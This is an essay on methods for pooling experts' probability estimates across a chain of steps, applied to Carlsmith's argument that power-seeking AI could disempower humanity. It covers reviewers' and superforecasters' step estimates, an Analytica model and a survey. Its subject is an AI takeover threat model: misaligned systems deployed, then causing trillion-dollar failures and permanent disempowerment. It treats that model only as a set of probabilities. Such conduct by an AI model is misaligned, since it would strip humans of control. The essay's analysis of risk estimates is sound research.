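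Long chains can produce large gaps of the kind in panel C. Suppose five people estimate the probabilities of five steps, and each doubts a different step, giving it 5% and the others 90%. The median for every step is 90%, and multiplying the five medians gives 59%. But each person's total is about 3%, so the median total is also about 3%. Everyone doubts one step, but the step medians don't reflect this because the other four people give that step 90%.

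The covariance identity therefore can't explain a gap between medians. The superforecasters' two figures, 0.2% from multiplying the steps and 1% for the total, were both medians, so explaining the difference requires the individual answers.

### Logarithmic pooling depends on how we divide the outcomes

Logarithmic pooling extends the geometric mean of odds to questions with more than two outcomes. It takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The analyst first has to decide what counts as an outcome, and there are several reasonable ways to do this for a chain of steps.

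In the earlier example, Ann gave each of two steps a probability of 0.9, and Ben gave each 0.1. The coarsest division has two outcomes: both steps happen, or at least one fails. A finer division has three: the first step fails, the first happens but the second fails, or both happen. The finest has four, because it also distinguishes whether the second step happens when the first does not. For this last division, we again assume that each person treats the steps as independent.

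| Outcomes | Geometric means | Sum | Both steps, logarithmic | Both steps, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four: both; only the first; only the second; neither | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.36 | 25% | 41% |
| Three: both; only the first; first fails | 0.09, 0.09, 0.30 | 0.48 | 18.75% | 41% |
| Two: both; anything else | 0.09, 0.434 | 0.524 | 17.2% | 41% |

The geometric mean for "both" is always √(0.81 × 0.01) = 0.09, but the sum we divide it by depends on how we group the other outcomes. In the four-outcome version, "only the second" and "neither" contribute 0.09 each, or 0.18 together. If we merge them into "first fails", Ann's probability for the merged outcome is 0.10 and Ben's is 0.90, so it contributes √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.30. If we then merge "first fails" with "only the first", the result contributes √(0.19 × 0.99) = 0.434, compared with 0.39 when the two are separate.

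If several outcomes are merged into one, the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for the merged outcome is at least as large as the sum of the geometric means for the separate outcomes. For two forecasters with equal weights, this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and Hölder's inequality extends it to larger groups and unequal weights. So if we keep "every step happens" as a single outcome, dividing the other outcomes more finely can raise the group's probability of catastrophe but never lower it.

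This also means that, with the geometric mean of odds, pool-then-multiply never gives a lower result than multiply-then-pool, whatever the covariance. Multiply-then-pool is logarithmic pooling with two outcomes. Pool-then-multiply gives the same number as logarithmic pooling over every combination of steps, if we treat each person's answers as probabilities of independent events. If Ann and Ben swap their second answers, so that both totals are 9%, multiply-then-pool gives 9%, but pooling the odds of each step first still gives 25%.

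Aida and Bjorn's figures vary much more. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.4% with two outcomes, 0.7% with seven outcomes defined by where the chain breaks, and 21% with all 64 combinations.

The seven-outcome version needs only the answers that a chain collects. The 64-outcome version also needs probabilities for later events in worlds where earlier steps failed, which nobody asks for. But when the outcomes record where the chain breaks, disagreement about later steps can lower the group's probability for earlier ones. In Ann and Ben's three-outcome version, the group's probability for the first step is (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.48 = 37.5%, although pooling that step alone gives 50%. Their disagreement about the second step reduces the weight of every outcome in which the first step happens. For Aida and Bjorn, disagreement about the later steps lowers the first step's probability from 77% to 32%.

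Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which logarithmic pooling changes a probability that both forecasters agree on. Rodrigo and Stefan each put the chance of no rain at one half. Rodrigo gives heavy rain a chance of one sixth and light rain one third, and Stefan does the reverse. If the outcomes are rain and no rain, the pooled chance of no rain is 50%. If heavy and light rain are separate outcomes, it rises to just over 51%. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* therefore defines the geometric pool only relative to a specified set of outcomes.

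### Merging outcomes

Linear pooling gave 41% for all three divisions because the average of sums equals the sum of the averages. Merging outcomes before pooling therefore gives the same result as merging them afterwards, which statisticians call the marginalisation property. This property is equivalent to the condition that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.

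Linear pooling is essentially the only rule with this property. Elkin and Pettigrew state the theorem that any rule meeting two conditions is a weighted arithmetic mean with fixed weights. The first condition is that the group's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second is that if all members give an event the same probability, the group does too. They credit the theorem to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981).

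Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, reach the same conclusion from a weaker requirement about agreement. They consider at least three mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility. They assume that the group's probability for each outcome depends only on the members' probabilities for that outcome, and is zero if all of theirs are zero. These assumptions hold if and only if the group uses a weighted arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every outcome.

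The theorem requires at least three outcomes. Lehrer and Wagner note that with only two, many nonlinear rules also satisfy its assumptions. So for a single yes-or-no question, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds. A two-step chain meets the requirement because it can break at the first step, break at the second, or run to the end.

### Conditioning on a step

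Logarithmic pooling has a different consistency property, called external Bayesianity. This means that if everyone in the group learns the same new information and agrees on how probable it was under each hypothesis, the group reaches the same opinion whether it pools before or after updating. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the only formula with this property is logarithmic pooling with non-negative weights that add up to one.

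Learning that a step has happened is information of this kind. With three outcomes, Ann and Ben's logarithmic pool gives 18.75% to both steps and 37.5% to the first, so the group's probability for the second step given the first is 18.75 / 37.5, or 50%. Pooling the odds of their answers for the second step directly also gives 50%. Linear pooling gives 82% if the group pools before dividing, but 50% if it pools their answers for the second step directly and keeps their weights equal.

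Genest's theorem depends partly on its regularity conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, describe all externally Bayesian formulas and give conditions under which the group's opinion must be proportional to a geometric average.

For two people, linear pooling with fixed weights is consistent with updating only if one of them has all the weight or they agree on one of the two steps. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Madansky (1964).

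Pennock and Wellman report Genest's result that no rule can have both marginalisation and external Bayesianity if it must also adopt the members' opinion when they agree about everything and must not simply copy one member. An analyst who wants a total that doesn't depend on how the outcomes are divided therefore has to let the forecasters' weights change as steps happen. This drawback seems small for Ann and Ben, because the bent-coin argument was already a reason to give Ann more weight after the first step happened.

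### Preserving independence

Linear pooling can make two events dependent even when every forecaster considers them independent, as it did for Ann and Ben. In 1977, Robert Laddaga raised this objection to Keith Lehrer's proposal to form a consensus by weighted averaging. He argued that the defect was serious because people usually have theoretical reasons for deciding which events are independent.

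Lehrer and Wagner replied with a second theorem. They kept the assumptions of their first, including the minimum of three outcomes, and added that whenever all members consider two propositions independent, the group must too. The only rules that meet all these conditions are those that always adopt one particular member's probabilities, so they gave up the independence requirement.

Lehrer and Wagner defended the decision with an example about horses. Someone who gives winning probabilities for horses a, b and c could happen to make "a or b wins" independent of "b or c wins". That would be a coincidence of arithmetic, so the forecaster would have no reason to care whether the group's probabilities preserved it. They allowed in a note that independence does matter in some situations, such as repeated trials, where averaging can produce puzzling results. Laddaga's complaint is still reasonable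 for chains, because people choose the steps in a chain for their importance.

A nonlinear rule helps only in small problems. Logarithmic pooling always preserves the independence of two events when it combines the probabilities of their four combinations. Pennock and Wellman illustrate this with the forecasters who gave two independent events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in one case, and 0.8 and 0.6 in the other. The logarithmic pool gives the events probabilities of about 0.667 and 0.550, and gives a probability of 0.367 that both happen, which is the product of the two.

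The guarantee disappears with more outcomes. Pennock and Wellman cite a theorem by Genest and Wagner (1987) for five or more outcomes. It covers rules that make the group's probability for each outcome proportional to some function of the members' probabilities for that outcome alone, without letting any single member dictate the result. No such rule preserves every independence the members agree on. Three yes-or-no events have eight combinations, so the theorem already applies to them.

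Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, finds that, with a few exceptions, averaging rules that treat group members as equals also fail to preserve independence in every case. He proposes methods that preserve only the independence that matters in a particular case and do not require one formula for every possible set of opinions.

A related result by Pennock and Wellman applies more directly to chains. They prove that essentially no rule can pool each conditional probability separately, as the first stage of pool-then-multiply does, and also depend only on the members' joint distributions. Switching from means to odds therefore can't remove the dependence on how the analyst arranges the steps. In their earlier example with events A and B, arithmetic means gave 30% or 33% depending on which event came first, and the geometric mean of odds gives 31% or 36% for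 the same opinions.

### The dispute over means and odds

Multiplying each forecaster's estimates first avoids this dependence, but the result still depends on which average of the totals is used. For Aida and Bjorn, the choice is between 47% and 0.4%.

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, citing external Bayesianity and its record on questions with known answers. In a comparison of 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with more recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. These results are for probabilities that people stated for individual questions, and may not carry over to totals calculated by multiplying the estimates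 for six steps.

Sevilla also argues that the arithmetic mean wastes the information in extreme forecasts. If an outsider gives an event 10% and a well-informed insider gives it 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. Lowering the insider's forecast to 0.01% leaves that mean at about 5% but reduces the geometric mean of odds from about 1% to 0.3%.

In a chain, however, a forecaster can reach an extreme total without giving an extreme answer at any step. Aida's total of one in a million is the product of six answers of 10%. If she halved each answer to 5%, the geometric mean of odds for the totals would drop from 0.4% to 0.05%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 47%. Any general tendency to answer too low would compound over the six steps before the totals were pooled.

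*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, illustrates the problem with an example in which two experts forecast the exact sequence of a coin's next 20 tosses. One treats the coin as fair and gives every sequence a probability of about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert is claiming special knowledge, even though 10% is the more moderate number. The first expert's tiny probability is just the product of 20 ordinary 50% steps.

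Another objection in the essay is that after averaging odds, the probabilities of exclusive outcomes may not add up correctly. Suppose three experts each assign 50% to one of three exclusive outcomes and 25% to each of the others, and each expert favours a different outcome. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, and these add up to only 97.5%. Rescaling raises each outcome to one third, but then the group's probability for the first outcome rises only because someone also asked about the other two. The same problem arises with a chain of steps when the analyst starts recording which step fails.

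The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the geometric mean of odds can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one option is certain to be worth 10, and another is worth 500 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. One expert gives the event a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the second option worth about 25 on average, more than the certain 10. The geometric mean of odds makes it worth only about 5. Ord thinks the second option is the right choice because there is a fair chance that the expert who said 10% is correct. If the prize were large enough, he would take the gamble however low the other expert's estimate was.

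Ord's argument doesn't favour the arithmetic mean in every calculation. Suppose two experts put the annual chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%. Their expected lifespans for it are 10 years and 1,000 years, which average 505. Averaging the annual chances first gives a lifespan of only about 20 years, and using the geometric mean of odds gives about 100. Ord preferred to work out the consequences of each expert's view and then average the results, as multiply-then-pool does for a chain of steps. He later added that the ideal method would use the whole spread of estimates. Sevilla replied that the group should first settle on one best distribution and calculate from that. For a chain, the two approaches give the same result if the group averages entire joint distributions.

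One high forecaster can keep the arithmetic mean high. With nine copies of Aida and one Bjorn, the mean total is 9.4%, almost all of it from Bjorn, while the geometric mean of odds is about 0.0005%. Critics of the odds rule point to the opposite problem, that a single forecaster who answers zero on any step brings the group's total to zero.

Sevilla accepts the arithmetic mean when the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, as in the bent-coin example. If Aida and Bjorn hold mutually exclusive assumptions about AI development, 47% is the appropriate figure. If each has part of the evidence, the group should combine that evidence, and taking the mean of their totals may not combine it well.

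Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with the same open mind about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Their combined data point to a fair coin, but the arithmetic mean of their opinions about the bias has two separate peaks, near 70% and 30%. The geometric pool correctly has a single peak at 50%. However, it matches what a person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it counts only half of the evidence from the 200 tosses the two people saw.

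We can turn this into a two-step chain by asking for the chance that the next two tosses both land heads. If both people start by considering every bias equally likely, their totals are about 49% and 9%, while their combined data give 25%. The arithmetic mean of the totals gives 29% and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%, so the geometric mean of odds is closer to the combined-data result here.

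Some defenders of the odds rule also reject step-by-step pooling. In the discussion of the survey behind the Aida and Bjorn example, one of them argued that the survey's main fault was treating answers at different stages as independent, and recommended combining each person's total using the geometric mean of odds. Ord's reasoning leads to the arithmetic mean of the same totals. Both methods multiply each person's estimates before combining them, but their results for Aida and Bjorn differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

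## Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecaster panel

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for its six steps. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews and a spreadsheet of the answers. Leopold Aschenbrenner dated his review August 2021, and Carlsmith added reviews by Eli Lifland and Ben Levinstein in October 2022 and July 2023. The figures include each person's probability for each step, so we can calculate the group's total in both orders, though they are too old to use as current estimates of risk.

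### The reviewers' answers

The spreadsheet lists each reviewer's main objections, their probability for each step, and a separate overall probability of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith did not add an average, a median or any other group figure.

Nine reviewers answered all six steps. In the table below, the steps are (1) APS systems become possible, (2) strong incentives to build them, (3) safe systems are much harder to build, (4) trillion-dollar failures, (5) permanent disempowerment, and (6) existential catastrophe. The product column shows each person's six answers multiplied together.

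| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
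| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The highest product is about two million times the lowest. Thorstad, who later published a critique of Carlsmith's argument, estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that safe systems would be much harder to build and a 1 in 200 chance that failures would grow into disempowerment.

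None of the other three reviewers gave six usable numbers. David Wallace left the last step blank. An anonymous computer scientist left out the third step and gave only upper or lower limits for several others. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, merged some of the steps.

For eight of the nine reviewers who gave complete estimates, the stated total is close to the product of the steps. The review form may have encouraged this. Ben Garfinkel's completed copy, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, lists Carlsmith's six probabilities and their product of about 5% just before the question about the reviewer's own overall probability. Garfinkel replied that his answers implied 0.4%. The reviewers probably calculated most of the totals from their step estimates instead of judging the overall risk separately, so those totals add little information beyond the steps.

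### The group total in both orders

The nine complete sets of answers give the following group totals.

| Rule | Pool-then-multiply | Multiply-then-pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 1.3% |

Multiplying each person's answers together before combining them across people doubles the result with the arithmetic mean, but cuts it by more than half with the median or the geometric mean of odds.

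The step medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%. Six of the nine reviewers have totals below that. The median total is 3.5%, from Christian Tarsney, whose answers are at or below the median on every step. The two figures differ because most reviewers doubted at least one step, but they doubted different ones. The anonymous engineer gave trillion-dollar failures only 10%, Garfinkel gave the difficulty of building safe systems 15%, and Aschenbrenner gave disempowerment 20%.

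Thorstad has a large effect on the geometric mean of odds. Without him, the pooled total rises from 1.3% to 5.2%, while the arithmetic mean of the totals rises only from 11.2% to 12.6%.

### Plain and reach-weighted step averages

The 5.6% comes from multiplying the plain averages at each step. To get step averages that multiply to 11.2%, we have to weight each person's answer by the probability they assign to reaching that step.

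| Step | Plain average | Reach-weighted average | Running product, plain | Running product, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 67.2% | 64.1% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 52.2% | 61.6% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 57.6% | 66.1% | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 53.3% | 73.7% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
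| 6. Existential catastrophe | 83.8% | 94.0% | 5.6% | 11.2% |

The covariance is negative at the start of the chain. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel thought APS systems fairly unlikely by 2070, but each gave an 80% chance of strong incentives if such systems became possible. The anonymous engineer and Thorstad thought the systems more likely, but put the chance of strong incentives at only 50% and 20%, respectively. Weighting by reach therefore lowers the average for incentives by about three percentage points. From the third step onwards the covariance is positive, and the weighted running product rises above the unweighted one.

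The largest change is at the disempowerment step, where the average rises from 53% to 74%. By that step, Daniel Kokotajlo, who answered 95%, has 32% of the weight, and Lifland, who answered 80%, has 27%. Thorstad, who answered 0.5%, has almost none.

The weighting also reduces the influence of one high answer. The anonymous engineer gave trillion-dollar failures only a 10% chance, but gave disempowerment a 90% chance if they happened. This resembles the invented forecaster Fay, who gave a high probability to a step she expected to face only in an unusually bad world. The engineer's 90% gets about 11% of the weight in a plain average and about 2.5% in the reach-weighted average.

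Aschenbrenner's case is harder. His 20% for disempowerment gets less than 4% of the weight, largely because he gave APS systems only a 25% chance of becoming possible by 2070. But Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, based the 20% on a separate argument. He expected other advanced AI systems and rival powers to keep a misaligned system in check, much as competition restrains states and companies today. If APS systems did arrive by 2070, this would count against his view of how fast AI advances, but not obviously against his view of competition, yet reach-weighting gives less weight to both.

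### Two reviewers and most of the average

Kokotajlo and Lifland together account for about 73% of the 11.2% mean. Their products, each divided by nine, contribute 4.8 and 3.3 percentage points, and the other seven reviewers contribute the remaining three points.

The arithmetic is sound, since each of the two has the same one-ninth weight as everyone else. If there is a one-in-nine chance that Kokotajlo's 44% estimate is right, that possibility alone contributes almost five percentage points to the combined estimate, whatever the other eight believe.

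Averaging the steps first still leaves the estimate dependent on Kokotajlo and Lifland, though less so than averaging the totals. Without them, the pool-then-multiply estimate falls by half, from 5.6% to 2.8%, and the multiply-then-pool estimate falls by about two-thirds, from 11.2% to 3.9%.

The dependence matters partly because one worried reviewer's answer on a late step can change the result a lot. If Kokotajlo had given disempowerment 50% instead of 95%, the average total would have dropped from 11.2% to 8.9%, and the pool-then-multiply result only from 5.6% to 5.1%.

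The result also depends on who took part. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so there is no reason to think that two in nine informed people share Kokotajlo's and Lifland's level of concern. The average would be very different if the group had included one such reviewer, or four. The 11.2% is a fair summary of these nine people's views if we consider them equally credible, but it is weak evidence of what a larger group of experts would say.

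### Stated totals and merged steps

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he stated a total of 65%. In a discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he posted a chart of the probabilities implied by his six answers and said his real view was "somewhat more pessimistic" because of the multiple-stage fallacy, the downward bias that Carlsmith had warned could affect long chains.

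A small bias at each step would be enough to explain the gap between Kokotajlo's stated total and the product of his step answers. Six equal answers multiply to 44% if each is about 87%, and to 65% if each is about 93%. If his step answers are too low for the reasons he gives, his stated total is the better guide to his view. But people can misjudge a total when they estimate it directly, which is why analysts divide the question into steps.

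Using the stated totals instead of the products raises the nine reviewers' mean from 11.2% to 13.6%, almost entirely because of Kokotajlo. The median stays at 3.5%.

Soares presents a different problem. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument, which has three steps:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070;
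- it is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy;
- deployed unsafe systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Soares answered 85%, 95% and 95% for the three steps that Carlsmith had put at 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's answers multiply to 77%, which he thought was a bit too low. He had made the estimates quickly, without properly allowing for the multiple-stage fallacy, and he also expected some risk from events outside the three steps, such as the accidental deployment of an unsafe system. The spreadsheet therefore records his total as more than 77%.

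Soares divided the argument differently, so only his answer on the first step corresponds directly to one of the original six steps. Including that answer in the step averages raises the pool-then-multiply result from 5.6% to 5.8%. Including his total of 77% raises the average of totals from 11.2% to 17.7%. An analyst who pools each step therefore leaves out most of the answers from Soares, the most pessimistic reviewer.

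One way to include Soares is to merge all the steps after the first into a single step, the probability of catastrophe given that APS systems are possible. For the original nine reviewers, this raises the pool-then-multiply result from 5.6% to 9.9%. Including Soares raises it further to 15.0%.

Garfinkel gives another reason for merging steps. He found trillion-dollar failures and disempowerment hard to judge separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could be anything from a financial crash to a pandemic, and these would suggest very different things about what might follow. He would have preferred to skip the damage step and estimate disempowerment directly. Merging only those two steps raises the nine reviewers' pool-then-multiply result from 5.6% to 6.0%.

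Including people with incomplete answers can also move the mean and the median in opposite directions. All twelve reviewers gave some kind of total. If we count Soares's as 77%, Wallace's as 2% and the anonymous computer scientist's as zero, the mean of the twelve totals is 16.8% and the median is 2.75%. The mean is about three points higher than it was for the nine reviewers with complete answers, and the median is slightly lower.

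### The Good Judgment panel

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the same report. The superforecasters completed nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers.

In the first round, dated September 2022 in Carlsmith's spreadsheet, 21 superforecasters worked alone. The spreadsheet labels ten of them AI experts and eleven non-experts. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their answers. Others could also add forecasts there. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round of updates. The published group figure for each question is the median of everyone's last forecast.

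| Step | Carlsmith | Median, first round | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the steps | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
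| Median stated total | – | 0.3% | 1% |

In May 2023 the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower ones to the last three. Carlsmith reported their overall estimate as 1% and noted that it "differs somewhat" from the product of the step medians. Multiplying the medians gives about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage, 0.5% of disempowerment and 0.2% of existential catastrophe. He did not explain why the overall estimate was about five times the product.

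In the first round, the product of the step medians was instead about three times the median total. By May 2023, the product had fallen by about three-quarters, while the median total had more than tripled. This is possible because medians of separate questions don't have to move together, and because other people had joined the panel. The spreadsheet has individual answers only for the first round, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

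Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to the panel on the sixth and last step because he considered it largely a question of ethics rather than a forecast. Combining the panel's medians for the first five steps with Carlsmith's 95% for the sixth gives an overall estimate of about 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

Twenty of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for every step in the first round, so we can compare the two orders for them as well.

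| Rule | Pool-then-multiply | Multiply-then-pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.14% |

As with Carlsmith's reviewers, multiplying first raises the mean and lowers the median, and a few people account for most of the mean. Here, three of the twenty account for about 90% of it. The geometric mean of odds is zero in either order, because the spreadsheet shows one expert's probability of disempowerment as 0.0%.

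### The question about multi-stage bias

Good Judgment's survey included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy that the earlier reviewers did not get. The question was whether multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave a significantly different result from estimating the total probability directly, and if so, in which direction.

In the first round, eighteen superforecasters gave numerical estimates for six steps and a single numerical total. For thirteen, the total was about equal to the product of the steps. Four gave a higher total, and one gave a lower total (12%, compared with a product of 16%).

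The matching totals show little sign of a general downward bias, but they don't rule one out. Someone who multiplies their step estimates and enters the result as their total will show no gap, even if every step is too low. The match is evidence against the bias only if people estimated their totals independently of the steps.

A slight reluctance to give high probabilities can't explain some of the larger gaps. One expert's steps multiply to 0.007%, but their stated total is 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but their stated total is 15%. Each stated total equals that expert's probability of disempowerment given all the earlier steps. They may have read the overall question as asking for that conditional probability, or the match may be a coincidence. If they did misread it, using stated totals would bring their errors into the group's forecast.

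In a third case, the gap may come from averaging. One expert gave two forecasts for every question because the answers depended on what counts as strategic awareness, which is part of the definition of an APS system. Carlsmith averaged the two forecasts for each question. The averaged steps multiply to about 0.005%, while the averaged total is 0.1%. Averaging the steps before multiplying them can lower the product even when one person gave both sets of answers.

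### AGI and APS systems by 2070

The superforecasters also answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. In May 2023, their median forecasts were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. But they gave a median of 80% for the first step in Carlsmith's chain, that APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070.

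Carlsmith noted that the 40% and 80% estimates are technically compatible because they use different definitions, but questioned whether the difference justifies such a large gap. An APS system could arrive before AGI because it needs to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring real power. Still, anyone who held both estimates would have to give at least a 40% chance that APS systems will be possible by 2070 without AGI existing. The two medians may not describe any one person's view, but they suggest that estimates for the first step depend heavily on the definition.

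The definition also affects comparisons of the final risk. The panel estimated a 6% chance that losing control of AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070. Multiplying this by the 40% chance of AGI gives 2.4%, compared with the panel's direct estimate of 1% for Carlsmith's scenario. The two figures are compatible because Carlsmith's deadline is 130 years earlier and his scenario concerns a different kind of system.

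### The Analytica model

A team from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in Analytica, a program for building visual models. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six steps or select one or more of Carlsmith's reviewers. A setting controls whether the model keeps each reviewer's estimates together or draws the estimate for each step separately.

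When a user selects individual reviewers, the model multiplies each reviewer's answers separately and shows the totals side by side. The team gives 9.15% as the median among the reviewers. This is much closer to the 9.6% from multiplying the step medians than to the 3.5% median of the reviewers' totals, so it probably comes from pooling the answers at each step before multiplying.

To represent the spread of expert opinion, the model instead fits a bell-shaped curve to the log odds of the reviewers' answers for each step. It then draws a random value for each step, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times. The draws are independent, so a high value on one step does not make a high value on the next more likely. The team acknowledged that the real covariances are probably not zero.

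Most of the simulated experts are therefore hybrids of different reviewers. If the model drew from the nine reviewers' answers instead of from fitted curves, there would be 9⁶, or 531,441, possible combinations, and only nine would match a real reviewer's full set of answers. Kokotajlo's total is high because all six of his answers are high, and independent draws seldom produce six high answers at once.

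The simulated totals therefore tend to be lower than the real ones. In one version, half of the simulated experts have totals below 1% and one in ten has a total above 15%. Among the nine reviewers, three have totals below 1% and two have totals above 15%. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, and the fitted curves also affect the result, but we would expect breaking up the high forecasters' answers to shift the totals in this direction.

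The team also used the model to examine how greater uncertainty about each step affects the total risk. They started with Carlsmith's answers and gradually widened the range of possible values around each one. The median total risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. When the chain listed conditions for survival instead of steps towards catastrophe, greater uncertainty raised the median risk.

They argued that both effects are illusions, because someone deciding how likely a catastrophe is should use the mean, which barely changed. They explained the small change in the mean with the covariance identity, taking the covariance to be zero. The covariance is zero for the simulated experts because the model draws each step separately, but in the reviewers' actual answers it is large enough to double the mean total.

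## A survey that drew each step from a different person

The Analytica team simulated hybrid experts from curves fitted to the reviewers' answers. A health economist who posts online as Froolow built hybrids from the raw answers to a survey, and used them to argue that most people overestimate AI risk. He entered his essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker offering prizes for arguments that would change its views about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if someone invents AGI, and treated 3% as low enough to call for a major change of direction. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%.

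### The survey

Froolow recruited 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, including LessWrong. Fourteen of them described themselves as experts, fully or marginally.

His questions followed Carlsmith's chain, with some changes to suit the contest. He made them conditional on AGI having been invented, which removed Carlsmith's first step, and he set no deadline. He also added a step, that nobody would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task, to separate loss of control from misuse.

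| Step, given all earlier steps | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 2. Safe systems are at first much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| 3. Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| 4. AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
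| 5. It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total stated directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Each average in the table, apart from the products, is a geometric mean of odds. This method doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so Froolow changed these to 1% and 99%. As a result, someone who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

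The disempowerment step accounts for a little over half of the difference between the two products in the table, though Froolow thought it accounted for almost all of the difference between the experts and the rest. Replacing the full group's 57.0% with the experts' 75.9% raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, and using the experts' figures for the other five steps raises it to 29.6%.

Froolow acknowledged that he had no training in survey design, that respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and that he had not told them whether to assume that no other catastrophe would happen first. The respondents were also volunteers from communities that already worry about AI. Their answers are more useful for comparing ways of pooling forecasts than for estimating the risk.

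### Synthetic estimates

Froolow took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilisations when there seem to be many places for them to arise. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates for each factor in a formula for the number of civilisations, picked one estimate per factor at random, and multiplied the picks together.

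For the survey, Froolow picked a random respondent's answer to the first step, then a random respondent's answer to the second, and so on through all six. Multiplying the six answers gave one synthetic estimate, and Froolow generated 5,000 of these.

With six questions and 42 respondents, there are 42⁶, or about 5.5 billion, ways to combine one answer to each question, and only 42 of these are a real person's full set of answers. If everyone answered every question, about 69% of synthetic estimates would combine answers from six different people, and about one in 130 million would take all six from the same person.

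About 51% of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, the headline figure. Froolow cared more about the spread than about either average. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, with a small chance that we live in a very dangerous one.

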